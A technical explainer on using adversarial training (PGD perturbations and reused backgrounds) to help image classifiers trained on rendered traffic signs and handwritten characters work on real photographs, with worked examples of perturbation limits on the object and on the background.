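# Adversarial training to close the gap between synthetic and real images

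## Why classifiers trained on rendered images fail on real ones, and what adversarial training is

An image classifier learns from labelled examples to assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Suppose a developer trains one on clean drawings of German traffic signs, each tilted at random and pasted onto some background. The developer then runs it on a photograph of a speed-limit sign half in shadow behind a branch. Part of the red ring looks nearly brown, leaves cover one of the digits, and the camera has added grain and blur. None of the training images had these features, so the classifier may well give the wrong answer.

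The resulting loss of accuracy is called the synthetic-to-real gap, or reality gap, and it can be large on traffic signs. Jin and Rinard (2020), in *Towards Context-Agnostic Learning Using Synthetic Data*, measured it on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a collection of real photographs in 43 classes. A network trained on a single drawing of each sign, with random distortions and backgrounds, classified 72.0% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 98% for training on real photographs. Their remedy includes replacing each synthetic training image with the most damaging image in a small neighbourhood around it, a form of adversarial training.

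### What a renderer leaves out

People train on synthetic images largely because they don't have to label them by hand. A renderer is a program that produces an image from a description of an object, so the correct label is already known. (Here, rendering includes both pasting a drawing onto a background and fully simulating light.) Labelling photographs is slow. *Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher et al., 2025) cites an average of 90 minutes to annotate and check one street scene pixel by pixel. Rendering can also supply scenes that photographers seldom catch, such as dangerous traffic situations, or signs that Germany introduced only in 2020.

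Rendered images differ from photographs in several ways. The most obvious is occlusion. Jin and Rinard's renderer places the whole sign on top of its background, so nothing ever blocks it. A flat drawing also has no shading, and even renderers that simulate light only approximate it. *DeceptionNet* (Zakharov, Kehl and Ilic, 2019) contrasts the clean edges of synthetic images with the lens errors, compression artefacts and demosaicing traces in real ones. Demosaicing is the step in which a camera reconstructs full colour from a sensor that records one colour per pixel. The paper adds that a computer-aided design model can differ considerably from the physical object, in which case the rendered object is wrong however well the renderer simulates light. *Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real* (2026), a review of machine vision in factories, lists further sources of error, including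 worn materials, background fixtures and the placement of objects.

A better renderer can remove much of the gap. Sielemann and colleagues rendered 105,500 images of 211 sign classes with simulated shadows, motion blur, lens flare and sensor noise. On the 43 classes that GTSRB also contains, a classifier trained on these renders got 98.3% of the real photographs right, against 99.9% for the same kind of network trained on real photographs. A classifier trained on CATERED, an earlier dataset from a driving simulator, got 76.4%. That figure somewhat overstates the gap between synthetic and real images, because the CATERED-trained network got only 86.1% on CATERED's own test images. The newer renders also relied on some real data, since their dirt and scratches came from a generative network that had learned from more than 200 real worn signs. The renders still have little occlusion. Three quarters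 of the scenes include a tree, but mainly to cast shadows, and Sielemann and colleagues recommend adding more occluding objects in future versions.

### Realistic rendering, random rendering and real images

Making rendered images more realistic is one response to the gap, but how much it helps depends on which details the renderer gets right. Jin and Rinard cite earlier work by Saito and colleagues in which training on SynSign, a set of 100,000 synthetic signs on photographs of trees, roads and sky, gives 79.2% accuracy on GTSRB. That is only seven points higher than training on Jin and Rinard's own drawings on random backgrounds.

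Domain randomization takes the opposite course. It varies the renderer's settings at random and widely, so that real conditions fall inside the range covered in training. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to locate simple geometric objects on a table for a robot arm. For every training image they drew new values for

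- the number and shape of distracting objects on the table,
- the position and texture of everything on it, and the textures of the floor, the robot and the surroundings,
- the position, angle and field of view of the camera,
- the number, position and gloss of the lights, and the type and amount of image noise.

The textures were deliberately unrealistic (plain colours, gradients, checkerboards). On 480 webcam images, the network located objects to within about 1.5 cm on average, which was accurate enough for grasping. Its error on simulated images was only 0.3 to 0.5 cm, so the randomization did not fully close the gap.

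*Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real* warns that adding more images does not help by itself if they repeat the same assumptions about light and materials. Araya-Martinez, Tom and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *SynthRender and I-AsSET*. In their experiments on industrial parts, how they varied the images seemed to matter more than how many they used. They still describe the gap between synthetic and real images as a major open challenge.

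A third family of methods, domain adaptation, uses real images from the place of deployment. If the images are labeled, a developer can continue training on them. Otherwise, the usual aim is to make the synthetic and real images, or the network's internal representations of them, statistically alike. The drawback is that domain adaptation needs real images, and Zakharov and colleagues add that networks adapted to one set of real images can do worse on another. They also object to plain domain randomization, which they call "blind" because nobody knows in advance which random variations are useful. Adversarial training needs no real images, and it selects each variation by its effect on the model's current errors.

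### Loss, gradient and the size of a perturbation

Adversarial training modifies the ordinary training of a neural network, which adjusts a long list of numbers called the network's parameters, written together as θ. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how bad the network's answer is for an image x whose correct label is y. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3.

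The gradient of the loss is a list of its rates of change, one for each variable. Ordinary training uses the gradient with respect to the parameters and moves them slightly in the opposite direction, which lowers the loss. The same calculation also gives the gradient with respect to the image's pixels, written ∇ₓL. Slightly brightening the pixels where this gradient is positive and darkening those where it is negative raises the loss.

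Digital images usually store each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. A perturbation δ is a change added to these values. Two measures of its size are standard:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \delta_j^2}$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two norms can rank perturbations in opposite order. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Raising each value by 4 gives an L-infinity norm of 4 and an L2 norm of about 222, while changing a single value by 200 gives 200 for both norms. An L-infinity limit therefore lets every value change slightly but prevents a large change to any of them.

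The perturbation size, epsilon (ε), is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Researchers usually state it as a fraction of the pixel range, so an ε of 4/255 allows each value to change by up to four steps. A camera that stores images with 8 bits per channel discards differences smaller than 1/255. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued from this, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, that it makes no sense for a classifier's answer to change when every change to the input is smaller than the input's precision.

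### The two training objectives

Given m labelled images, ordinary training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, a textbook, writes the objective in essentially this form:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

Adversarial training puts a maximum inside the sum:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i)$$

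For each image, the inner problem is to find the allowed perturbation that raises the loss the most while the parameters stay fixed. The outer problem is to find the parameters that minimize the average of this worst-case loss. The label y stays the same, which assumes that no allowed perturbation turns one sign into another. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this min-max form the standard statement of the problem. If the worst-case loss at an image is small enough, no allowed perturbation of that image can change the classifier's answer.

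In practice, training alternates between the two problems. For each small batch of images, the program searches for a damaging perturbation of each image, then updates the parameters on the perturbed images. The search has to start afresh every time because a perturbation that damaged the previous version of the model may be harmless to the current one.

### Finding the worst image

A network's loss is too complicated a function of the pixels for anyone to compute the inner maximum exactly. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss. It starts at the training image plus a little random noise and repeats the update

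$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x^t + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps, and ∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y) is the gradient of the loss with respect to its pixels. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each entry, which is +1 where a brighter value would raise the loss and −1 where a darker one would. The step size η sets how far each value moves. The projection Π then returns the image to the allowed neighbourhood of the original x. Under an L-infinity limit, this means clipping each value to within ε of its original, and a second clipping step keeps every value between 0 and 255.

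For example, suppose a pixel has a value of 120, with ε = 4 and η = 2 on the 0 to 255 scale. Random noise moves it to 121. The gradient there is positive, so the first step raises it to 123. The second step would raise it to 125, but the projection limits it to 124. Because the other pixels have also changed, the gradient at this pixel may now be negative, in which case the third step lowers it to 122.

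The reason for discarding everything but the sign lies in the L-infinity limit, which gives each pixel its own allowance whatever the others do. If the loss were a straight-line function of the pixels, the most damaging choice would be to spend the whole allowance at every pixel, however small that pixel's influence. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues does this in one step from the original image:

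$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

FGSM needs one gradient calculation per image. PGD needs one per step, which can make training take several times as much computation, but it can adjust its direction when the loss curves. PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum, but when Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This suggests that gradient-based searches will seldom find a much higher loss, although they could still miss an isolated, higher peak.

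Random noise of the same size is a poor substitute for either method. Its effects on the loss mostly cancel across thousands of pixels, whereas the changes in an adversarial perturbation all raise the loss and so add up. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a perturbation size of a quarter of the pixel range. An ordinarily trained network misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM images. The error rate was 86.2% and 90.4% after training on two kinds of random noise, but 17.9% after adversarial training.

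### A defence put to another use

Researchers developed adversarial training to defend against deliberate attacks. Mądry and colleagues were concerned with attackers who alter an input to fool a face recogniser, a malware detector or a self-driving car. Jin and Rinard use the method without assuming an attacker. Their perturbations stand in for whatever the renderer left out, and they search for them only to produce harder training images.

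It is not obvious that adversarial training should close the gap between rendered and real images. Goodfellow and colleagues contrasted it with ordinary data augmentation, which applies changes that developers expect to meet in use, such as small shifts of the image. Adversarial perturbations are unlikely to occur naturally. Real changes can also be far larger than the perturbations used in training. A branch in front of a white sign can change pixel values by well over 100 steps, while a limit of 4/255 allows only 4.

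Early results nonetheless suggested a benefit beyond security. In the MNIST experiments, adversarial training also lowered the error on unaltered digits, from 0.94% to 0.84%. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, found a larger effect with an L2 limit. They trained networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, then froze them and fitted only a simple classifier on top for a new task. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the adversarially trained networks reached 95.5% accuracy and the ordinary ones 81.3%, even though adversarial training had made them less accurate on ImageNet. Both experiments used only real images, and the second relied on labelled examples from the new task, so they make it plausible that adversarial training helps classifiers trained on renders, but they don't test it.

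Two other methods have similar names and also appear in work on the synthetic-to-real gap. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks train against each other. One generates images, and the other estimates the probability that an image came from the real training data. The trained generator produces new images, and developers use it, for example, to make simulator output look more like photographs. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) presents domain-adversarial training, a form of domain adaptation. A second classifier learns to predict from the network's internal features whether an image is synthetic or real, and training adjusts those features so that this classifier fails while the main classifier still succeeds on the labelled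 synthetic images. The method requires real images, but they don't need labels.

Adversarial training as defined above uses a search over pixel changes as the adversary and involves no second network or real images. For this reason, Jin and Rinard call it "robustness training" instead.

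## How the method builds one training image

Jin and Rinard's program starts from a single drawing of each class and makes new images throughout training, instead of using a training set assembled in advance. They first described the procedure in *Learning From Context-Agnostic Synthetic Data* (2020) and revised it for the 2021 version of the paper, *Towards Context-Agnostic Learning Using Synthetic Data*. ("Context" is their word for the background.) Algorithm 1 is the general method, which they call greedy bias correction, and Algorithm 2 adapts it to images. The account below follows the 2021 version of Algorithm 2.

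### One round of training

The program keeps a store of backgrounds, one for each class. At the start of a round it fills the store with random backgrounds, and then it builds a batch of training images in several passes. Each pass begins with a random permutation, which assigns every class one background from the store. The program then goes through the classes and, for each one,

1. takes the drawing of that class and transforms it at random,
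2. pastes it onto the assigned background,
3. perturbs the result by PGD so as to raise the current classifier's loss,
4. adds the perturbed image to the batch, labelled with the class of the drawing,
5. puts the same image into the store as that class's new background.

At the end of a pass, the program swaps each stored background for a new random one with probability p. After the last pass, it updates the classifier on the whole batch and starts the next round with a new store.

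For traffic signs, each batch has five images of each of the 43 classes, or 215 in all. Jin and Rinard train a small five-layer network for 300 epochs of 20 batches each, which comes to 6,000 batches and about 1.3 million images, all made from 43 drawings. Most of the computation goes into step 3, because the search takes eight gradient steps per image.

### Transforming the drawing

The random transformations in step 1 determine what is left for the perturbation to cover. For traffic signs they are:

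- an affine transformation, which rotates the sign by up to 5 degrees either way, shifts it by up to 15% of the image's width and height, scales it to between 65% and 105%, and slants it by up to 5 degrees;
- a perspective distortion of every image, as if the camera saw the sign from an angle, with a strength setting of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1;
- colour jitter, which multiplies brightness, contrast and saturation by random factors between 0.2 and 1.8 and shifts the hue by up to 5% of the colour circle;
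- a box blur, which averages each pixel with its neighbours over a random width and height of 1 to 6 pixels;
- an exposure change, which adjusts all pixels by the same random amount between −30% and +50%.

These are mostly standard operations from PyTorch, a software library for neural networks. According to the documentation for *RandomAffine*, a single rotation value d means a range from −d to +d, and shifts are given as fractions of the image size.

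Handwritten characters vary more in shape than road signs do, so Jin and Rinard distort them more. For the MNIST digits, they allow 15 degrees of rotation and 40 degrees of slant and leave out the colour changes. For Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, they first thin every printed character to a skeleton and then thicken it again to give all strokes a standard width.

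All of these operations treat the whole sign alike. Colour jitter can make a sign much darker, but it cannot darken only the left half, and blur softens every edge by the same amount. The variation they miss is mainly local, such as a shadow across part of the sign, a patch of dirt, a reflection, or grain that differs from pixel to pixel. A perturbation complements them because it can change each pixel separately and so vary an image in these ways, though only by a few steps on the 0 to 255 scale.

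### Pasting and its limits

Jin and Rinard call the pasting step the observation function, which takes an object and a background and returns an image. For traffic signs, it cuts the transformed sign out of its drawing and lays it over the background. The transformations come before the pasting, so they do not change the background, and a dim, blurred sign can end up on a bright, sharp scene. No camera would produce that combination, but it prevents the classifier from relying on a match between the sign and its background.

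For digits and characters, the function instead blends the object with the background, giving the object twice the weight. A thin pen stroke leaves most of the background visible, so if the background already contains another digit, there has to be a rule for which of the two is the right answer. The unequal weights make the newer digit stronger. Each time the program reuses an image, the weight of everything already in it falls to a third of its previous value.

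Neither form of pasting can represent occlusion or shading. *Learning From Context-Agnostic Synthetic Data* gives this as the reason for the perturbation step, which Jin and Rinard call local refinement. The theoretical argument depends on the assumption that real photographs lie close enough to the pasted images for the search to cover them.

### The perturbation on four pixels

A small example shows what step 3 does. Suppose an image has four grey pixels, two on the object and two on the background. A linear classifier rescales the pixel values to run from 0 to 1, multiplies them by the weights 3, −2, 4 and −1, and adds up the results. It chooses the correct class if the total is positive and the other class if it is negative.

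Let every pixel move by at most ε = 4/255. To lower the score as far as possible, the search should darken each pixel with a positive weight and brighten each pixel with a negative weight, using the full allowance every time. Whatever the image, the score then falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} w \cdot (x+\delta) \;=\; w \cdot x - \epsilon \sum_j |w_j| \;=\; w \cdot x - \tfrac{4}{255}\,(3+2+4+1) \;\approx\; w \cdot x - 0.157$$

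For one particular image the calculation looks like this:

| Pixel | Region | Weight | Original value | Worst-case value | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | object | 3 | 120 | 116 | −12/255 |
| 2 | object | −2 | 150 | 154 | −8/255 |
| 3 | background | 4 | 30 | 26 | −16/255 |
| 4 | background | −1 | 150 | 154 | −4/255 |

The original score is 30/255, or about 0.118, so the classifier is right. The perturbed score is −10/255, or about −0.039, so the classifier is wrong, even though no pixel changed by more than four steps out of 255.

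For a linear classifier, the single step of FGSM finds this worst case exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM against a linear model that distinguishes handwritten threes from sevens. Changing each pixel by a quarter of its range raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. In the four-pixel example, PGD with Jin and Rinard's step size of 2/255 would reach the same point in two steps if it started from the original image. The other six steps would change nothing, because they help only where the loss is curved.

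The worst-case fall in the score grows in proportion to the number of pixel values, so the effect is greater in larger images than in the four-pixel example. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values. If every weight had a size of 2.5, the average in the example, the worst case would lower the score by about 120. Random changes of the same size would typically move it by about 2.

### What the classifier learns from the perturbed image

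The update at the end of the round treats the perturbed images as fixed, although the worst perturbation changes with the classifier's parameters. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, which implies that for continuously differentiable functions, the gradient of the loss at the worst image gives a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply in practice, because PGD only approximates the worst image and common networks are not differentiable everywhere. Mądry and colleagues still found that the worst-case loss fell steadily during training.

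A standard loss for two classes is log(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the score of the correct class. In the four-pixel example, the perturbation raises this loss from 0.636 to 0.713. Training can lower it again by increasing the score on the original image or by shrinking the weights, since smaller weights reduce the perturbation's effect on the score. The effect resembles that of a common technique that adds a penalty on the sum of absolute weights to the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues point out, however, that the adversarial penalty acts on the score inside the loss. Once the score is high enough, the loss is nearly flat and the penalty almost disappears, whereas the common technique keeps shrinking the weights.

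The two background pixels account for exactly half of the fall in the example. If backgrounds are random, those pixels carry no information about the class, and training can reduce their weights to zero without reducing accuracy. This is harder with real signs because the sign's position varies between images. No pixel position is always background, so the network has to learn what a sign looks like before it can disregard the rest. The perturbation directly trains the network to disregard the background only if the search may alter background pixels. In Jin and Rinard's main setting for traffic signs, the search alters only the sign, so the pressure to disregard the background comes from the choice of backgrounds.

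### Why an earlier training image makes a hard background

Step 5 is the "greedy bias correction" of Algorithm 1 in the form that Jin and Rinard use for images. They measure a background's bias by how far the classifier's predictions on it differ from its average predictions for the same objects over all backgrounds. A plain grey background probably has little bias, while one that makes many different signs look like stop signs has a lot, and training on it should correct more of the classifier's errors. Finding the most biased background would require testing many backgrounds against many objects after every update, so the greedy shortcut is to take an image that the program has just made.

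Suppose the program has made an image of a stop sign and the next permutation places a speed-limit sign on top of it. The classifier has learned to label red octagons with white letters as "stop", and parts of the octagon are still visible around the new sign. How much is visible depends on the random scaling. When a sign at 65% is centered on one of the same shape at 105%, about 62% of the older sign's area remains visible. A classifier that adds up evidence from the whole image may well answer "stop". The image is labeled "speed limit", so the update trains the classifier to give more weight to the sign in front.

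Other experiments support the premise that backgrounds from another class mislead classifiers. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the classifier predict the background's class, but most backgrounds had far less effect. The most effective background from an insect photograph made the classifier predict "insect" for 52% of the objects from other classes, and few came close to that. A recent training image is therefore likely to be a harder background than a random scene, but far from the worst case. However, Xiao and colleagues removed the original object from each background, while Jin and Rinard leave it in, which should mislead the classifier more.

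Xiao and colleagues also trained a network on images of objects with backgrounds from random classes. It was 22.3 percentage points more accurate than a network trained on the original photographs when tested on images whose backgrounds consistently came from a wrong class. It was somewhat less accurate on the original photographs, where the background is a useful clue.

*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) removes the original object from a photograph before reusing the background. One network finds the object, a second fills the hole with plausible scenery, and the program then pastes in a new object. This breaks the link between class and background and leaves no second object to conflict with the label. Jin and Rinard's version needs neither network and gives the classifier a more difficult image, but some of its training images contain large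 parts of two signs and only one label.

### The permutation and the resampling probability

Step 2 uses a permutation, so each stored background goes to exactly one class per pass, and no single image can dominate the batch. The permutation may match a class with its own earlier image. This happens to one class per pass on average, regardless of the number of classes, and makes the image easy to classify because the background supports the right answer.

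Random matching makes batches less difficult than they could be. In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) pasted eight kinds of object onto eight kinds of scenery and compared random matchings with the hardest of all 40,320 possible matchings. Li used one group of classifiers to find the hardest matching and tested it on other classifiers with new photographs. Mean accuracy was 50.3% over the random matchings and 43.7% on the hardest. Most of the difference came from two combinations, airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea, while the choice of background barely affected accuracy on dogs. A version of Algorithm 2 that looked for such combinations might therefore produce harder batches, but it would need an extra search. Li's backgrounds were scenery with no competing object, however, so the size of the benefit could be quite different for traffic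 signs.

The resampling probability p controls how many of the backgrounds are earlier training images. If p is 1, the program discards every stored image at the end of the pass. If p is 0, it keeps them all until the round ends, and signs pile up on top of older signs. If p is one half, about half of the images survive as backgrounds for the next pass. After enough passes, a quarter of the backgrounds would be earlier images that were themselves built on earlier images. Fresh backgrounds keep the classifier from seeing signs only in front of other signs, an arrangement that is rare on roads. Neither Jin and Rinard's list of training settings nor the README file of charlesjin's *synthetic_data*, the paper's public code repository, gives a value for p.

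The paper's 2020 pseudocode stores the pasted image for reuse as it was before the perturbation, while the 2021 pseudocode stores the perturbed image. It is unclear which makes the harder background. PGD computes the perturbation to reduce the classifier's confidence in the older sign's class, so a perturbed stop sign in the background may be less likely to make the classifier predict "stop". It may also make the classifier more likely to predict a third class that it already confuses with stop signs, in which case the new image tests a weakness that the unperturbed background would have missed.

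## How large the perturbation may be on the object and on the background

A perturbed training image keeps the label of the synthetic image it came from, so the perturbation must be small enough that the label stays correct. Changing a few strokes can turn a 30 km/h sign into an 80 km/h sign, and keeping the label "30" would then train the classifier to make an error. Changing the trees behind the sign doesn't affect the sign's meaning. A developer can therefore set a much looser limit on changes to the background than on changes to the object. The background still needs some limit, because an unlimited perturbation might add a second, larger sign there.

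The lower the object's contrast, the tighter its limit has to be. A limit of ε lets the search brighten a dark pixel by ε and darken a light one by ε, so it can erase any contrast up to 2ε. Black digits and a white sign are 255 steps apart, and a limit of 4/255 removes at most 8 of them. However, Jin and Rinard's program applies colour jitter first, and the lowest brightness and contrast factors (0.2 each) leave black and white only about 10 steps apart. A limit of 4/255 could then leave about 2 steps of contrast, while a limit of 16/255 could make the digits lighter than the sign. Images this dim are rare, but a limit that is safe for most images may not be safe for them.

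### Jin and Rinard's settings

Jin and Rinard used one setting for traffic signs and another for handwritten characters:

| Dataset | Steps | Step size | Limit (ε) | Sum of all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 8 | 2/255 | 4/255 "for the foreground only" | 16/255 |
| Digits (MNIST) | 8 | 1.6/255 | none | 12.8/255 |
| Characters (Omniglot) | 8 | 1.6/255 | none | 12.8/255 |

For digits and characters they describe the setting as "no projection (ε = 1)", where 1 stands for the whole range from black to white. PGD then never has to pull a pixel back towards its original value. The perturbation stays small anyway, because eight steps of 1.6/255 can move a pixel by at most 12.8/255. (The search starts from a little random noise, which adds slightly to this.)

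Without projection, the number of steps limits the size of the perturbation, so a longer search with the same settings also allows a larger perturbation. Doubling the steps would double how far a pixel value can move, and about 160 steps would be enough to turn black into white. In ordinary PGD, extra steps make the search more thorough without raising the limit.

A change of 12.8 steps is unlikely to alter a digit's label. With the 2:1 blending, a fully white stroke on a black background has a value of 170 if it belongs to the newer digit and 85 if it belongs to the older one. The most damaging perturbation would change these values to about 157 and 98, so the newer digit would still be clearly brighter.

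Each time the program reuses the image as a background, it cuts the earlier perturbation to a third, so the total from the steps stays below 12.8 × (1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + …) = 19.2 steps, however often this happens.

### Two readings of "foreground only"

The traffic-sign setting is ambiguous. Taken literally, "for the foreground only" means that PGD perturbs the sign by up to 4/255 and does not change the background, as assumed above. It could also mean that PGD perturbs the whole image but applies the limit only to the sign. Eight steps of 2/255 could then change a background pixel by 16/255, four times the limit for the sign.

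The background could change even more when the program reuses the image. Pasting, unlike blending, leaves the visible part of a background at full strength, so a second perturbation adds to the first. A round has five passes, so a background pixel could shift by up to 80/255 by the end of the round if no sign covers it and no new background replaces it.

Some details favour the reading that only the perturbation on the sign is limited. In the 2021 revision of *Learning From Context-Agnostic Synthetic Data*, Jin and Rinard give the object and the background different perturbation sizes, which would be an odd way to describe leaving the background unchanged. They also write that a version of the method with perturbations but no reused backgrounds makes use of the background, which is hard to explain if the perturbation never changes it. Their character experiments perturb every pixel without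 a limit, so for traffic signs they may have just added a limit where the perturbation could change the correct label.

The evidence above doesn't settle how large the perturbations may be, and the README in charlesjin's repository doesn't include their sizes. The training script in the same repository is the place to check.

### Regional limits on four pixels

The two readings train the classifier differently, and we can calculate by how much in the four-pixel example. Each pixel i has its own limit εᵢ. The only change to PGD is in the projection, which now clips each pixel to within εᵢ of its original value.

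The linear classifier in the example has weights of 3 and −2 on the object's pixels and 4 and −1 on the background's. As before, the most damaging perturbation uses each pixel's full allowance, so the worst-case score is

$$\min_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon_i} w \cdot (x+\delta) \;=\; w \cdot x - \sum_i \epsilon_i |w_i|$$

With a limit of 4/255 on the object, its two pixels lower the score by (4/255)(3 + 2), or about 0.078. If the background can move by 16/255, its two pixels lower the score by (16/255)(4 + 1), or about 0.314. The original score was 0.118, so the results for three choices of limits are:

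| Object limit | Background limit | Fall due to object | Fall due to background | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 0.078 | 0 | 0.039 (correct) |
| 4/255 | 4/255 | 0.078 | 0.078 | −0.039 (wrong) |
| 4/255 | 16/255 | 0.078 | 0.314 | −0.275 (wrong) |

If the search alters only the sign, the classifier still gives the right answer. With the loose background limit, the background weights account for four fifths of the fall, and shrinking them is the quickest way to reduce the worst-case loss.

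### Why a loose limit discourages the use of a region

Putting the worst-case score into the standard two-class loss gives

$$\log\Big(1 + \exp\big(-\,w \cdot x + \textstyle\sum_i \epsilon_i |w_i|\big)\Big)$$

The sum in this expression is an L1 penalty in which each absolute weight is multiplied by its pixel's perturbation limit. With limits of 4/255 on the object and 16/255 on the background, the penalty for a weight on a background pixel is four times that for an equal weight on an object pixel.

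Whether an adversarially trained classifier should use a pixel depends on how the difference between the classes compares with the perturbation limit ε. Suppose the classifier sees only one pixel, which has an average value of 110 in one class and 100 in the other, and the two classes are equally common. The classifier multiplies the pixel by a weight w and adds a constant. Raising w slightly from zero increases the average score of the correct class by w times half the difference between the classes, or 5w/255. The worst perturbation lowers the score by εw, so using the pixel helps only if ε is smaller than 5/255. At a limit of 4/255 the classifier should give the pixel some weight, and at 16/255 it should ignore the pixel.

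A loose background limit thus removes weak clues from the background, such as a slight difference in brightness that happens to accompany one class in the training images, but a strong clue can remain. If the two averages were 150 and 100, half the difference would be 25 steps, which is more than the 16 steps allowed by a limit of 16/255, so the classifier would still use the pixel.

This derivation is exact only for linear classifiers. In a neural network, a pixel has no single weight, and its influence depends on the other pixels. Adversarial training probably also pushes a network to rely less on the background, but the formula can't predict how much less.

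A loose limit on every pixel would also make the classifier stop using useful evidence from the object. *SORA* (2026), which introduces a fast form of adversarial training with adaptive step sizes, reports experiments on CIFAR-10 with the same limit for all pixels. Accuracy on unperturbed photographs was 87.9% with a training limit of 4/255, 79.9% with 8/255, 72.2% with 12/255 and 67.7% with 16/255. Both the training and the test images were real photographs, so the experiment shows how much a large limit lowers accuracy on them, but not whether it might help a classifier trained on renders. A loss of 20 percentage points is still a good reason not to raise the limit on the object to 16/255.

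### How other researchers vary the limit across an image

Setting different perturbation limits for the object and the background requires a map of which pixels belong to the object. For synthetic images, this map is exact because the program sets where the sign is pasted. For photographs, researchers have to find the object by other means, and they also have different reasons for using unequal limits.

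*Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification* (2019) locates the object with a bounding box, a rectangle drawn around it. The method sets ε to zero inside the box and perturbs only the pixels outside, the reverse of perturbing only the sign. Small changes to the background alone made Inception v3, a standard image classifier, misidentify some photographs. The corners of the box usually contain some background, which the search leaves unchanged.

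The closest parallel to a tight object limit and a loose background limit is the "dual-perturbation" attack in *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (2020). At each step, it searches the two regions separately, with a small ε for the object and a large one for the background, and merges the results before computing the next gradient. The paper argues that people look mainly at the object, so an attacker can change the background more without arousing suspicion. For the same reason, the search also penalizes changes that make the background stand out. A developer who only needs correct labels doesn't need this penalty, because an image with a garish background is still good for training as long as the sign in front of it remains legible.

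The perturbation can also differ between the object and the background when no limit is set by region. *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (2021) measures the size of a perturbation by LPIPS, a distance that approximates how different two images look to people by comparing a neural network's internal features for them. The search put a larger share of the change in the background with LPIPS than with an L2 measure, which suggests that background changes count for less in such a distance.

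In tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space* (2021) found that classifiers were far more vulnerable to perturbations of the object than of the background. An adversarial search may therefore need to allow larger perturbations in the background to have a comparable effect. The balance could differ for classifiers trained on renders, which may rely on the background more or less than those trained on photographs.

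### Methods that give important pixels the larger limit

Some researchers do the opposite and reduce the limit on the less important pixels. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training*, first tested whether it matters which pixels have the lower limit. They divided CIFAR-10 images into quarters and trained two networks with a limit of 6/255 in one quarter and 12/255 in the other three. Moving the lower limit from the bottom right to the upper left raised accuracy from 76.8% to 78.0% on unaltered images and from 46.8% to 47.7% on perturbed images. These differences are small and come from two training runs, so they may be partly due to chance.

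The full method uses a heatmap of the regions that most influence the classifier's current answer. Pixels in those regions keep the full limit ε, and the rest get a limit 1/255 lower by default. The classifier's heatmaps are unreliable early in training, so the first 20 epochs use the same limit for every pixel. On three sets of photographs, the method improved accuracy on unaltered images with little or no loss of robustness to attack.

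Zhang and colleagues also show heatmaps in which their classifiers concentrate more on the object, for example a horse, than ordinary adversarially trained ones do. The linear argument implies the reverse, because a lower limit reduces the penalty for using the background. A reduction of 1/255 may be too small to matter much, or the method may protect whatever the classifier currently relies on, which may include parts of the background. Selected heatmaps are also weaker evidence than a measurement over a whole test set. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about applying the linear argument to networks.

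Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, developed a more general formula for data other than images. They replace the usual limit on δ with

$$\|\Omega\,\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$$

where Ω is a matrix that sets how much each change counts. If Ω has entries only on its diagonal, each input gets its own limit. For example, with the L-infinity norm and an ε of 4/255, an entry of 1 for object pixels and 1/4 for background pixels gives limits of 4/255 and 16/255.

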